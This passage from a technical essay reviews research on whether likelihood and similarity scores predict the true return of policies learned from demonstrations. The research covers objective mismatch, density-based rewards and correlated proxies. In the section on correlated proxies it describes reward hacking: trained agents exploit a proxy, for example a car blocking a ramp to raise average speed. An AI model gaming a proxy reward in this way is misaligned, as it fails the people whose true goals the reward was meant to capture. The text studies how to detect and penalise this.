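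Their selection rule also looks very noisy. The algorithm stores only the latest observation, so it seems to compare the candidates on a single action. Suppose an agent takes the best of four actions 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. One candidate has these probabilities, while an overconfident one gives the best action 95% and splits the rest evenly. The rule would pick the overconfident candidate whenever the agent takes the best action, which is 70% of the time. Over 100 actions, the accurate candidate's total log-likelihood is almost always higher, by about 32 nats on average. Keeping a running total for each candidate would therefore be much more reliable, and would require storing only one extra number per candidate. If the algorithm scored each action before learning from it, the total would also be a held-out log-likelihood.

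### One objective, very different returns

*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* compares more algorithms on harder tasks. It argues that ML-IRL, IQ-Learn and f-IRL, like its own algorithm PIRO, all maximise the likelihood of expert behaviour. The table shows the average true return of these four algorithms and behavioural cloning over five runs, each based on a single expert trajectory.

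| Task | Expert | PIRO | ML-IRL | IQ-Learn | f-IRL | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5926 | 5967 | 5383 | 3590 | 980 | 1632 |
| Humanoid | 5501 | 5955 | 5573 | 1848 | 470 | 418 |
| Walker2d | 5525 | 5644 | 4795 | 3023 | 244 | 384 |
| Hopper | 3633 | 3362 | 3316 | 3425 | 362 | 1034 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,266 | 12,587 | 11,873 | 3826 | −1 | 221 |

On Ant, the returns of the four IRL algorithms range from 980 to 5967. Likelihood may be a poor objective, if f-IRL found a reward that has a high likelihood but produces a bad policy. It could equally be a good objective that f-IRL failed to optimise. The table gives returns but no likelihoods, so we can't use it to distinguish between the two explanations.

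Some of the algorithms may have been poorly optimised. The experimenters kept most of each algorithm's original settings but standardised the batch sizes and the number of training steps, so some may have stopped training too early. As explained earlier, the objectives of IQ-Learn and f-IRL may also differ from pure likelihood.

Behavioural cloning is the most direct way to make the demonstrated actions likely, because no reward function restricts which policies it can represent. But its return on HalfCheetah was only 221, less than 2% of the expert's. A large network can fit 1000 demonstrated steps closely and still choose poor actions in other states. The IRL algorithms also run their policies in the environment, which exposes the policies' mistakes. The table doesn't report the likelihood of the training demonstration, but even a high value would therefore be weak evidence of a good policy.

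An appendix reports a measure of fit alongside return for two versions of the algorithm on CartPole. With an adaptive penalty on changes to the reward, the KL divergence averaged 226.3 during training and the final policy's return was 313.6. With the much larger penalty from the theorem, the divergence averaged 648.9 and the return was 19.1. As hoped, the version that stayed closer to the expert had the higher return, but this is a single comparison.

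The KL values are also strangely high. CartPole has two actions and the experiment used γ = 0.9, so by the paper's definition a uniformly random policy would have a divergence of at most log 2/(1 − 0.9), or about 6.9. Either both versions predicted the expert far worse than chance, or the experimenters calculated the divergence in another way. Discounting also shrinks the difference in returns. The better version earned 16 times as much as the other without discounting, but only 10.0 against 7.1 with discounting, because a step 50 moves ahead has a weight of 0.005. A likelihood with the same discounting would also give little weight to how the policy behaves late in an episode.

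### Policies that copy the expert

Behavioural cloning allows a simpler test, because it fits the policy directly to the demonstrations, without a reward model. The usual score is validation loss, the error in predicting the expert's actions on held-out demonstrations. If the policy's actions follow a normal distribution with fixed variance, the policy with the lowest squared error also has the highest likelihood.

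Codevilla and colleagues (2018) studied this score for self-driving cars in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. They found that two models with the same prediction error could drive very differently, but that choosing better validation data and a better error measure made the offline score considerably more informative.

In a simple balancing task, two imitators can have the same error and perform very differently. Let x be the distance from balance. Without correction, x grows by 10% at each step. The expert corrects by −0.15x, so x shrinks to 95% of its previous value. One imitator overcorrects, with −0.21x, and another undercorrects, with −0.09x. Both differ from the expert by 0.06x, so they have the same squared error on the expert's states. The first imitator's x shrinks to 89% of its previous value at each step, so it balances better than the expert. The second imitator's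 x grows by 1% at each step, so after 1000 steps it is about 21,000 times larger.

The undercorrecting imitator becomes stable as soon as its correction exceeds 0.10x. Near that threshold, a training update that barely changes the loss can determine whether the policy stays up. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (Block et al., 2023) reports this kind of sensitivity: within a single training run, a cloned policy's return swung sharply between updates while the loss hardly changed. The paper traces the swings to the random noise in each update, which unstable dynamics amplify over a long episode. Averaging the network's weights over recent updates was surprisingly effective at reducing the swings.

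Choosing among copies of a policy saved at regular intervals during training is therefore hard. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar and colleagues (2021) found that the copy with the lowest validation loss could be much less successful than the best copy from the same run.

Hussenot and colleagues (2021) were more optimistic in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*. They trained more than 10,000 agents in nine environments and tested several substitutes for the unknown reward. With a suitable substitute, they could often choose good enough settings for the algorithm. The two findings are compatible, because range restriction makes it harder to pick the best of several similar policies than to avoid bad settings.

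A newer driving study shows how badly a statistical match can mislead. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) built models of human drivers from recordings of German motorways. They compared each model with real drivers on speed, acceleration, distance to the car ahead and speed relative to it. The table shows the average KL divergence over these four features, where lower means more human-like, and how the models drove in simulation.

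| Driver model | Average KL divergence | Crash rate | Rate of leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned neural network | 0.03 | 63% | 75% |
| Random accelerations | 0.05 | 91% | 52% |
| Gipps (rule-based) | 0.23 | 0% | 0% |
| IDM (rule-based) | 0.31 | 0.06% | 0% |

By this measure, the cloned driver is the most humanlike of the eight models in the study, although it crashes in most runs. Even a driver that accelerates and swerves at random scores better than the rule-based drivers, which almost never crash. This is probably because the measure compares each feature separately, so a model can score well by braking as hard and as often as people do, even if it brakes at the wrong moments. The likelihood of the drivers' actions would penalise that, because it depends on the action in each situation. The result is therefore stronger evidence against comparing overall distributions than against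 using likelihood.

### Lambert's thousands of dynamics models

Researchers have studied the gap between likelihood and performance most directly with dynamics models, which predict the next state from the current state and action. In this setting the true reward is known and the dynamics have to be learned, which is the reverse of many IRL problems. Both approaches fit a model by likelihood and then use it to choose actions with high returns.

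*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its name. It arises when people fit a model to one objective and hope it will also do well on another. The dynamics model learns to maximise the log-likelihood of observed transitions, and that objective does not depend on which transitions matter for the task.

They collected 1000 models of cartpole and 2400 models of half-cheetah. All came from PETS, an algorithm that uses a learned model to predict the results of many possible action sequences and then follows the most promising one. For each model, they measured the average reward over ten trials and the log-likelihood on three kinds of data:

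- expert trajectories with high rewards
- trajectories that PETS collected while learning
- transitions that cover the whole range of possible states and actions

On expert trajectories, Lambert and colleagues found some tendency for models with higher likelihoods to earn higher rewards, but with many exceptions. The tendency weakened as the data covered more of the state space, and with full coverage there was no clear trend on either task. The half-cheetah models also split into two groups on the expert data, which they attribute to early trials in which the robot got into a position from which it could not recover.

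The pool of models probably makes likelihood look more useful than it would be for an analyst with one dataset. PETS retrains its half-cheetah model as it gathers data, so later models are trained on more data than earlier ones. More data tends to improve both the predictions and the reward, so likelihood and reward would be correlated across the pool even if likelihood did not predict which of two models trained on the same data earns more reward.

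The test set's coverage affects the correlation between likelihood and reward because a model does not need to be accurate everywhere. A cartpole controller that keeps the pole upright never uses predictions of how the pole swings when it hangs down, but a test set that covers all positions gives those predictions a lot of weight. Expert trajectories concentrate on the relevant states, but they contain few of the mistakes that a controller has to recover from.

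### When to stop training

Lambert and colleagues also tracked cartpole models during training. They trained 50 models of each type on data from the full grid of states and tested the controller after every pass through the data. For the models that predict a probability distribution, reward peaked at a very different point in training from the lowest validation loss. After 500 passes, validation loss was still falling slowly, but the controller had already begun to get worse. Training until the held-out likelihood stopped improving would therefore have meant training past the best controller.

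When Lambert and colleagues tested the same models on trajectories that a controller had followed, the prediction error began to rise before the reward fell, so this validation set would have given an earlier warning. They found this encouraging because it suggests that the mismatch may be preventable in simple tasks. However, models trained only on a controller's own trajectories soon became worse at predicting the rest of the state space, so a low loss on familiar data did not guarantee accurate predictions in new situations.

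### A worse model with a slightly higher likelihood

Lambert and colleagues attacked a cartpole model taken from the end of a PETS run. The controller earned a reward of 176 using this model, which had a log-likelihood of 4.827 on validation data. (The log-likelihood can be positive because the states are continuous, and a probability density can exceed one.) They adjusted the model's last layer to make the controller earn less, using CMA-ES, a search method that tries random variations and builds on the most successful. They heavily penalized any drop in the validation likelihood.

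The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the log-likelihood improved slightly. The search had changed only about 1% of the network's parameters. Lambert and colleagues plotted an example in which the original and altered models led to similar plans except around step 25, where a small error in the altered model greatly changed the outcome.

The experiment proves that a higher likelihood does not guarantee a better controller, even between two nearly identical models. It is little evidence of how often ordinary training produces such a model, because this one came from a deliberate search. The search also used the validation likelihood at every step, so those data were no longer held out, and the altered model might have lost some of its small advantage on fresh data. Still, an analyst would have no reason to reject it, and a planner that searches for high predicted returns may find and exploit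 similar errors without anyone intending it.

### Why accuracy on old data is not enough

There is a theoretical reason to fit dynamics models by likelihood. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound on the difference between a policy's return in the learned model and its return in the real world:

difference in return ≤ √2 × γ × Rmax/(1 − γ)² × (√model error + 2√policy change).

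Here the model error is the average KL divergence between real and predicted transitions over the states that the data-collecting policy visited. The policy change is at least the largest KL divergence, in any state, between the new policy and the data-collecting policy. Rewards lie between −Rmax and Rmax.

A higher likelihood reduces only the model error. If γ = 0.99 and Rmax = 1, no two returns can differ by more than 200, yet a policy change of 0.01 gives a bound of about 2800 even when the model error is zero. The bound is this large because a model can be perfect on the old policy's states and wrong about the states that a new policy reaches. Keeping the new policy close to the old one would help, but planning is usually meant to find a better policy quickly.

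Wei and colleagues add that model error may never reach zero in a complex environment, however much data there is, because the model may be too simple or have the wrong form. Choosing the model by likelihood then determines where the remaining errors fall, regardless of their consequences.

Reward models can fail in the same way, as in the earlier example where an optimiser always chose the disastrous route D.

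### Remedies for objective mismatch

To emphasize the transitions that matter, Lambert and colleagues made each transition's weight fall exponentially with its distance from the expert's trajectory, so the model fits best along that trajectory. On cartpole, this improved performance when data was scarce, but results became more variable with larger datasets. Training only on states very close to the expert's trajectory hurt performance, because the controller failed when it drifted away.

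They call the method impractical when the best trajectory is unknown in advance. This is less of an obstacle in learning from demonstrations, which supply a good trajectory. But drifting away remains a problem, especially if the learned reward encourages behaviour that the expert never showed.

Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers with other solutions and sorted them into four families:

- **Distribution correction** gives data different weights to make up for a mismatch between the learned model and the real world, or between an old policy and the current one.
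- **Control as inference** treats learning the model and choosing actions as parts of one probability problem.
- **Value equivalence** looks for a model that gives the right values to states or policies, even if it predicts other details badly.
- **Differentiable planning** makes the whole planning process adjustable by gradients, so that the model can learn directly from the return.

Value equivalence is the most common of these. A model could satisfy it without being able to predict how leaves move beside a road, as long as it correctly predicted the consequences of steering.

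Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train the model and the policy on a single objective, which is a lower bound on the logarithm of the true expected return. For a single random outcome with a positive reward, the bound is

log(true average reward) ≥ average of [log reward + log(real probability / model probability)],

where the average on the right is over outcomes drawn from the model. It holds for any model that allows every real outcome, because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms.

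Suppose a gamble pays 4 or 1 with equal chance. Its average reward is 2.5, and log 2.5 is 0.916.

| Model of the gamble | Probability of winning 4 | Expected log-likelihood of real outcomes | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.693 |
| Optimistic | 0.8 | −0.916 | 0.916 |

The accurate model has the higher likelihood, but the optimistic one gives the better bound, which here equals the true value. This difference can change a decision. Suppose the alternative is a sure reward of 2.2, whose logarithm is 0.788. Under this objective, an agent using the accurate model takes the sure reward, while an agent using the optimistic model takes the gamble, which has the higher average reward. The objective's extra term penalises transitions that are less likely in reality than in the model, and this stops the optimism from inflating the estimate.

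The simple version of the bound can be loose for longer tasks, but Eysenbach and colleagues also derive a version that is exact under certain assumptions. The real transition probabilities are unknown, so the method trains a classifier to distinguish real transitions from the model's and estimates the ratio from its output. The guarantee holds only if the classifier is perfect. Eysenbach and colleagues report that a practical algorithm loosely based on the bound performs about as well as earlier methods, and better on some tasks that require a lot of exploration.

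These remedies are hard to transfer to IRL because they mostly use the true reward to decide which errors matter. Using the learned reward instead would be circular, since a wrong reward would emphasize the wrong errors.

A Bayesian approach seems more promising for IRL. Wei and colleagues point out that, from a Bayesian viewpoint, learning from single transitions is theoretically optimal as long as the policy accounts for the remaining uncertainty. On this view, the likelihood is sound, and the mistake is to keep only the reward that scores highest. Exact calculations are usually intractable, but an analyst with 30 fitted rewards could keep all those whose held-out likelihoods are close to the highest and look for a policy that does reasonably well under each of them. This would guard against errors that the candidates do not share, but it would not help with the habitual driver, for whom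 every well-fitting reward ranks the worst road first.

### Simulated people as training partners

Jiang and colleagues built their driver models to test whether the most human-like model is also the best one for training a robot. They used eight driver models to train self-driving cars on a simulated motorway, and six models of a person handing over an object to train a robot to receive it. For each model, they trained three policies with different random seeds. They then tested every policy against all the human models in the same task, using versions fitted to separate recordings or participants.

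They tested each score as a selection rule by using it to choose a training model and measuring the regret of that choice. A regret of 0 means that the chosen model's policy earned the highest average reward, and 1 means that it earned the lowest. Although none of the scores is a likelihood, each also measures how closely a model reproduces recorded human behaviour. The table gives four of the scores, and the last three compare trajectories after compressing each trajectory to a few numbers.

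| Score | What it measures | Regret, driving | Regret, handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average KL divergence | Match on separate features such as speed | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Fréchet distance | Match in average and spread | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Coverage | How much of the human data the model comes close to | 0.00 to 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Density | How closely the model's trajectories cluster around human ones | Mostly 0.01, once 0.85 | 0.07 |

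Selecting by average KL divergence gave the best partner for driving, the cloned neural network, which crashes in 63% of runs. For handover it gave the worst partner, a model based on movements learned from individual human demonstrations, which looked more human than most of the others. Density did well in the table, but its regret was usually between 0.44 and 0.61 when Jiang and colleagues compressed the driving trajectories with a neural network instead.

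Training with the same driver model used in the test was not always best either. Against IDM drivers, the policy trained with IDM earned an average of 26.9, and policies trained with five of the other models earned more. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reckless drivers teach a car to handle difficult situations, much as hard examples can make other learning systems more robust. This benefit seems to have a limit, because policies trained with the random drivers did poorly.

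The evidence for a general mismatch is weaker than it looks from the number of comparisons. The Fréchet distance had a regret of 1 in all 14 handover settings, but these settings changed only how the trajectories were represented. They used the same six models and rewards, so the 14 results amount to one bad choice repeated. Jiang and colleagues also compare each score with a "random selection" baseline, but they calculate it as the average regret of all the scores, so a score can beat it and still do worse than picking a model at random.

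The test may favour training against reckless driver models. Each policy is scored by its average reward against all eight driver models, five of which crash in at least 44% of runs. A policy that has learned to avoid dangerous drivers will do well on that average, even if another policy would be better on a real motorway, where most drivers are more predictable. The training models could therefore rank differently if the policies were tested against real people.

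## Training a policy to maximise the score

A score can rank recorded trajectories well and still be a bad training target. Suppose one in 10,000 of an agent's runs is a disaster that gets the highest score, and the score is accurate for all the others. An analyst who picks the highest-scoring of 10 recorded runs has a 0.1% chance of picking a disaster, while one who picks from 100,000 is almost certain to. The score and its correlation with true reward are the same in both cases. Training a policy is an even more thorough search, because each update moves the policy towards whatever scored well in the last round. It can therefore reach behaviour that the original agent would almost never produce by chance.

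### A fitted density as the reward

Liu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Based Imitation Learning*, train policies on a density fitted to the expert's state-action pairs. Their method, EBIL, first estimates the density and then uses it as an unchanging reward for ordinary reinforcement learning. They write the density as

p(state, action) = exp(−energy) / Z,

so common pairs have low energy, and the reward is minus the energy, up to a linear rescaling.

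They avoid calculating Z by learning the slope of the log-density, which doesn't depend on Z. They add random noise to each recorded pair and train a network to remove it. If an expert's speed is usually near 10, a noisy reading of 10.5 probably came from a lower speed, so the best correction is downwards, towards higher density. For normally distributed noise with variance σ², the best correction is exactly σ² times the slope of the noisy data's log-density. The network outputs an energy whose slope matches these corrections.

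The policy also receives a bonus for entropy. The KL divergence from the policy's visits to the expert's is the policy's average energy minus the entropy of its visits, plus a constant. That entropy is the sum of the variety of the states and the randomness of the actions. Liu and colleagues keep only the randomness of the actions, which gives an upper bound on the divergence when the states are discrete. Standard algorithms can optimise the resulting objective, but it doesn't reward the policy for visiting as many different states as the expert did.

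"Energy-Based Imitation Learning" describes EBIL and maximum-entropy IRL as "two sides of the same coin", which seems too strong. Suppose an expert at a fork goes left 80% of the time, and each road then continues for nine more steps without further choices. Maximum-entropy IRL infers that the return is higher on the left by log 4, and its policy also goes left 80% of the time. But the density of visits is four times as high on the left at each of the ten steps, so a reward equal to the log of the density adds the log 4 difference ten times. A policy trained on that reward, with the bonus for random actions, goes left with odds of about a million to one.

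The table shows the average true return of EBIL and GAIL, which updates its classifier as the policy changes. Each method had four demonstrations.

| Task | Quality of demonstrations | EBIL | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | Suboptimal | 2335 | 329 | 2637 |
| Humanoid | Suboptimal | 472 | 300 | 1515 |
| Hopper | Suboptimal | 1041 | 1673 | 1407 |
| Walker2d | Optimal | 3027 | 4093 | 4807 |
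| Hopper | Optimal | 2402 | 3118 | 3286 |
| LunarLander | Optimal | 238 | −86 | 255 |

EBIL did better on some tasks and GAIL on others, but the two halves of the table are not directly comparable. Liu and colleagues report results from the final policy for suboptimal demonstrations and from the best saved policy for optimal ones. Using the final policy hurts GAIL because its training is unstable.

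EBIL's return of 1041 on Hopper looks suspicious because its spread is only 0.5. The standard version of the task gives 1 point for each step the robot stays upright, for up to 1000 steps, plus a reward for forward speed. A robot that stood nearly still would get a return just above 1000 with almost no variation.

Liu and colleagues found that a well-trained energy model could be hard to learn from, because its reward gave little guidance in states the expert rarely visited. On Hopper and Walker2d, a "half-trained" model gave smoother rewards and produced better policies. They compared models by training time rather than likelihood, but the result suggests that the best-fitting density need not produce the best policy.

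### Broad and narrow densities

Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, try to give the policy guidance further from the demonstrations. They add noise to the demonstrations at 50 levels, from very broad to almost none. Broad noise makes the reward rise gradually towards the demonstrations, so it can guide an untrained policy from far away, while narrow noise concentrates the reward close to the expert's behaviour. Training starts at the broadest level, moves to a narrower one when the learned return has risen enough, and moves back if the return falls.

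A simulated humanoid learned from recordings of people's movements, which did not include the underlying actions. The baseline was Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), which trains a classifier alongside the policy, much like GAIL. The table shows the average distance in metres between the humanoid's pose and the person's.

| Motion | Recordings | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
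| Running | 26 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

NEAR performed about as well as AMP when there were many recordings, but much worse when there was only one. Diwan and colleagues point out that NEAR has to model the expert's whole distribution, whereas AMP only has to distinguish the expert from the policy. The reported errors cover only the 20 highest-reward runs out of several thousand, so a typical run may look less like the expert.

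The learned return often dropped when training switched to a narrower noise level. Diwan and colleagues attribute this to some of the policy's movements then falling outside the region where the new reward is well defined. Their formula suggests a different explanation. They use one network for all the noise levels and divide its output by σ, so each switch multiplies every reward by about 1.17. This does not change which movements score highest, but if most of the rewards are negative at that point, the return drops even if the policy behaves exactly as before.

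Changing the scale can still affect training, because the method passes rewards through a function that flattens extreme values. Switching noise levels instead of using a fixed one reduced the error on the crane pose from 1.38 to 0.94 but made almost no difference to walking or running.

Both methods can also reward a policy for moving back and forth without making progress. In a task where a point moves around a plane, Liu and colleagues found that the agent tended to go back and forth near the start, so they added a bonus for exploring along one axis. Diwan and colleagues found that policies could get stuck in poor behaviour if the recordings contained the same movements in both directions. A density over single movements gives a high reward for familiar steps in either direction, so a policy can keep collecting reward by alternating between them. If no expert recording contains such a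 loop, ranking the recordings would not reveal the problem.

### High density on unfamiliar inputs

A density can fail badly at penalising behaviour unlike anything in the demonstrations, as image models show. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the image model Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured its log-likelihood on new photographs from the same set and on SVHN, a set of pictures of house numbers.

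The house numbers were more likely, averaging 2.389 bits per dimension against 3.464 for the new photographs, where fewer bits mean a higher density. Each image consists of 3072 values, so the total difference is about 3300 bits, and the density of a typical house number was about 2 to the power of 3300 times as high. Histograms of the likelihoods of individual images showed the same shift, so a few unusual pictures did not cause it.

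The same thing happened with two other kinds of model and with other pairs of datasets. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the photographs. The effect lasted throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it.

Glow transforms each image into simple random noise through reversible steps. Its log-density therefore has two terms, one for how likely the noise is and one for how much the transformation stretches space around the image. Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected that the stretching term caused the gap, because it was much higher for house numbers. But when they retrained the model with the same stretching for every image, house numbers still scored higher. For this simpler model, they could explain the gap by the average and variance of each dataset and the curvature of the model's log-density.

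A difference in variance alone can produce a large gap in log-density. Suppose the familiar images consist of 3072 independent numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Even a model that has learned this density exactly gives unfamiliar images with the same mean but half the standard deviation a log-density 1152 nats higher on average. The image with the highest density has every number equal to zero, although the familiar images almost never look like that.

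If a robot's joints swing independently and each is most often near its middle position, the posture with the highest density has every joint in the middle. A policy trained only to maximise the density of postures would freeze there, even though the expert was always moving.

### Density depends on the coordinates

*Energy-Based Imitation Learning* and similar methods also have a problem that even perfect density estimation would not solve. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) considers a detector with a perfect density model. Whether an input is abnormal should not depend on whether someone records it in ordinary coordinates or as angles and a distance from the origin. But changing coordinates stretches some regions and squeezes others, which changes the density by different amounts at different points.

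Suppose a runner covers 100 metres at speeds spread evenly between 10 and 20 metres per second.

| What the analyst records | Density at the fastest speed compared with the slowest |
|---|---|
| Speed | Equal |
| Time taken | 4 times as high |
| Speed squared | Half as high |

All three rows describe the same runs. A policy trained to maximise the density would run as fast as possible if the analyst recorded times, and as slowly as possible if the analyst recorded squared speeds. If the analyst recorded speeds, every speed in the range would score the same.

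Some uses of likelihood avoid this problem. Relabelling discrete actions does not change their probabilities. A change of coordinates also does not affect a comparison of two models on the same held-out demonstrations, because it multiplies both models' densities by the same factor at each point. The full KL divergence between the policy's visits and the expert's is unaffected too, since it depends on a ratio of two densities. But EBIL keeps only the action part of the entropy, so its results can still depend on how the analyst records the states.

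Likelihood ratios are also commonly used to detect unfamiliar images. One version compares the original model with a second model trained on altered images, so that properties common to both cancel out. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) tested this with models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, using house numbers at nine levels of brightness as the unfamiliar images. It measured AUROC, here the probability that the detector ranks a random house number as more unfamiliar than a random photograph. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

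The result depended heavily on how the images were altered for the second model. The average was 0.901 with one alteration and 0.139 with another, far worse than guessing. A third alteration scored 0.995 on very dark house numbers and only 0.312 on very bright ones. The paper's method, ROSE, averaged 0.894 and never fell below 0.807.

These are fixed sets of test images, but a policy rewarded for seeming familiar could choose the detector's inputs, so it could exploit even a failure at a single brightness.

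### Proxies that correlate with true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a general theory of how a good score fails when a policy is trained to maximise it. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. They call a learned or hand-written reward an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

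In one example, a few self-driving cars help to manage traffic where a ramp joins a motorway. The true goal is short journeys and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under normal driving. But a car trained to maximise average speed learns to stop on the ramp forever, which lets the motorway traffic flow freely while everyone behind the car waits. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so it had almost no effect on the correlation measured under normal driving.

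A learned reward can qualify as a correlated proxy if it predicts the true reward accurately. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if its mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, the correlation is at least 1 − ε. Taking the worst case over the learned reward's variance tightens this bound to √(1 − ε). For example, an error of 19% of the variance then guarantees a correlation of at least 0.9 instead of 0.81.

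A high likelihood gives no such guarantee, as the shaped reward in the corridor example showed.

### Low error and high regret

Regret is the true reward a policy loses compared with the best policy. It can be high even when the proxy's average error is low. Suppose the base policy's true reward per step has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is correct except in state X, where the true reward is −5 and the proxy gives +5. The base policy spends one step in 10,000 in X.

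The squared error in X is 100, but it adds only 0.01 to the average, and the correlation between the two rewards is about 0.995. If no other state has a proxy reward as high as 5, a policy trained on the proxy will stay in X whenever it can, earning 5 per step under the proxy and −5 under the true reward. If the base policy visited X only once in a million steps, the error there could be ten times as large for the same average. If it never visited X, an error of any size there would leave the average unchanged.

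The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which Laidlaw and colleagues use for their main theorem, also shows when low error is enough. If the base policy spends at least a fraction m of its time on every state-action pair, then

regret per step ≤ 2 × √(mean squared error / m),

for the policy that maximises the proxy. In the example, if X is the rarest pair, m is 0.0001 and the bound is 20. To guarantee a regret of at most 1, the mean squared error would have to be 0.000025 or less, 400 times smaller than it is. Low error therefore controls regret if it is low relative to how rarely the data cover the least common behaviour. Expert demonstrations rarely provide such coverage.

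### Penalising unfamiliar behaviour

The alternative to covering everything is to keep the new policy near the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true improvement ≥ (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r,

where each improvement is over the base policy and in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. The chi-squared divergence, χ², compares how often the two policies visit each state and action. To calculate it, divide the new policy's frequency by the base policy's, average this ratio over the new policy's visits, and subtract 1. The theorem requires the new policy to avoid anything that the base policy never does.

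For a policy that always stays in X, the ratio is 10,000, so χ² is 9999. The policy improves the proxy by 5, but the penalty is about 10, so the theorem guarantees only that the true reward falls by at most 5.01. It actually falls by 5, so the bound is almost exact here.

Now suppose both rewards are +1 in another state, Y, where the base policy spends 20% of its time. A new policy doubles this to 40% and reduces its time in every other state proportionally. The proxy improvement is 0.25 and the penalty is 0.05, so the theorem guarantees a true improvement of about 0.20. Maximising the proxy minus this penalty therefore favours spending more time in high-reward states that the base policy already visits often, and rules out X.

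Many methods penalise the KL divergence instead, including the usual way of training language models on human preferences. The KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the ratio, so for the policy that stays in X it is only log 10,000, or about 9.2. This penalises a policy much less for visiting very unfamiliar states.

Another common penalty compares the actions the two policies take in each state, but not the states they reach. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin each time kept the actions close to the base policy's but took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty of this kind can guarantee an improvement in general, whichever of the usual divergences it uses.

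The penalties were tested in five settings, each with a different base policy. The table shows the median true reward over five runs for four of these settings, and higher is better. The gridworld is a small game about watering tomatoes, in which the proxy gives extra reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered.

| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Glucose (thousands) | Gridworld |
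|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, training on the proxy made the policy worse than the base policy in every setting, although the proxy and the true reward had been correlated on the base policy's behaviour. The χ² penalty on states and actions prevented this each time. It recovered most of the possible gain in the glucose task but little of it in the pandemic task, where a much better policy may have required behaviour that the base policy rarely showed. In the gridworld, training on the proxy with this penalty even produced a better policy than training on the true reward, which suggests that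 the true-reward run had not found the best policy. In the fifth setting, a language model, the χ² penalty did slightly better than the KL penalty.

The results are somewhat optimistic because, for each penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues report the strength that gave the highest true reward. Someone learning from demonstrations could not choose the strength this way. The theorem gives a recommended strength of √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, but calculating r also requires the true reward. They found that the χ² and state-based penalties worked well over a wider range of strengths, so a rough guess may be good enough.

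In learning from demonstrations, the natural base policy is the expert or a close copy, so the relevant correlation r between score and reward is measured over the expert's own states and actions. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the guaranteed improvement is at most (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times the square root of χ². That factor is 0.87 when r is 0.99, but only 0.20 when r is 0.38, as in the earlier example of range restriction. A policy that has to stay close to the expert is then guaranteed little improvement.

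## Likelihood and quality in language models

Language models offer a large-scale test of the same question. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the text with that token added. The current text and the chosen token fully determine the new state, so the luck term from earlier disappears. The prompt is the starting state, and each prompt has its own set of possible answers, just as each taxi trip had its own set of routes.

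### Demonstrations and comparisons

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers written by people or by another model. Training raises the log-probability of each token in the answer given the text before it. These log-probabilities add up to the log-likelihood of the whole answer, so supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning applied to text.

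Training a language model on demonstrations doesn't require a reward model, but the trained model still defines a reward. A theorem by Cao and colleagues shows that the log-probability the model gives each token is one of the many rewards that explain its behaviour perfectly. An answer's return under that reward is its log-likelihood, which depends heavily on length. A 10-token answer has a probability of about 11% if each token has a probability of 0.8, while a 100-token answer has a probability of only 0.6% even if each token has a probability of 0.95. Researchers therefore often use the average log-likelihood per token, or the perplexity, which is the exponential of minus that average. A perplexity of 3 means that the model gives a typical token a probability of about one third.

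Reward models for language models usually learn from comparisons, in which a person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, which maximises the likelihood of the recorded choices. This method uses the same comparison formula as Metz and colleagues, in which each answer's chance of being picked is proportional to exp(reward). In their experiment the alternative was random behaviour, but here both answers are often competent, so the reward model has to learn finer distinctions. Adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to one prompt leaves their chances of being picked unchanged, so the scores are comparable only within a prompt.

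### Preferred answers that become less likely

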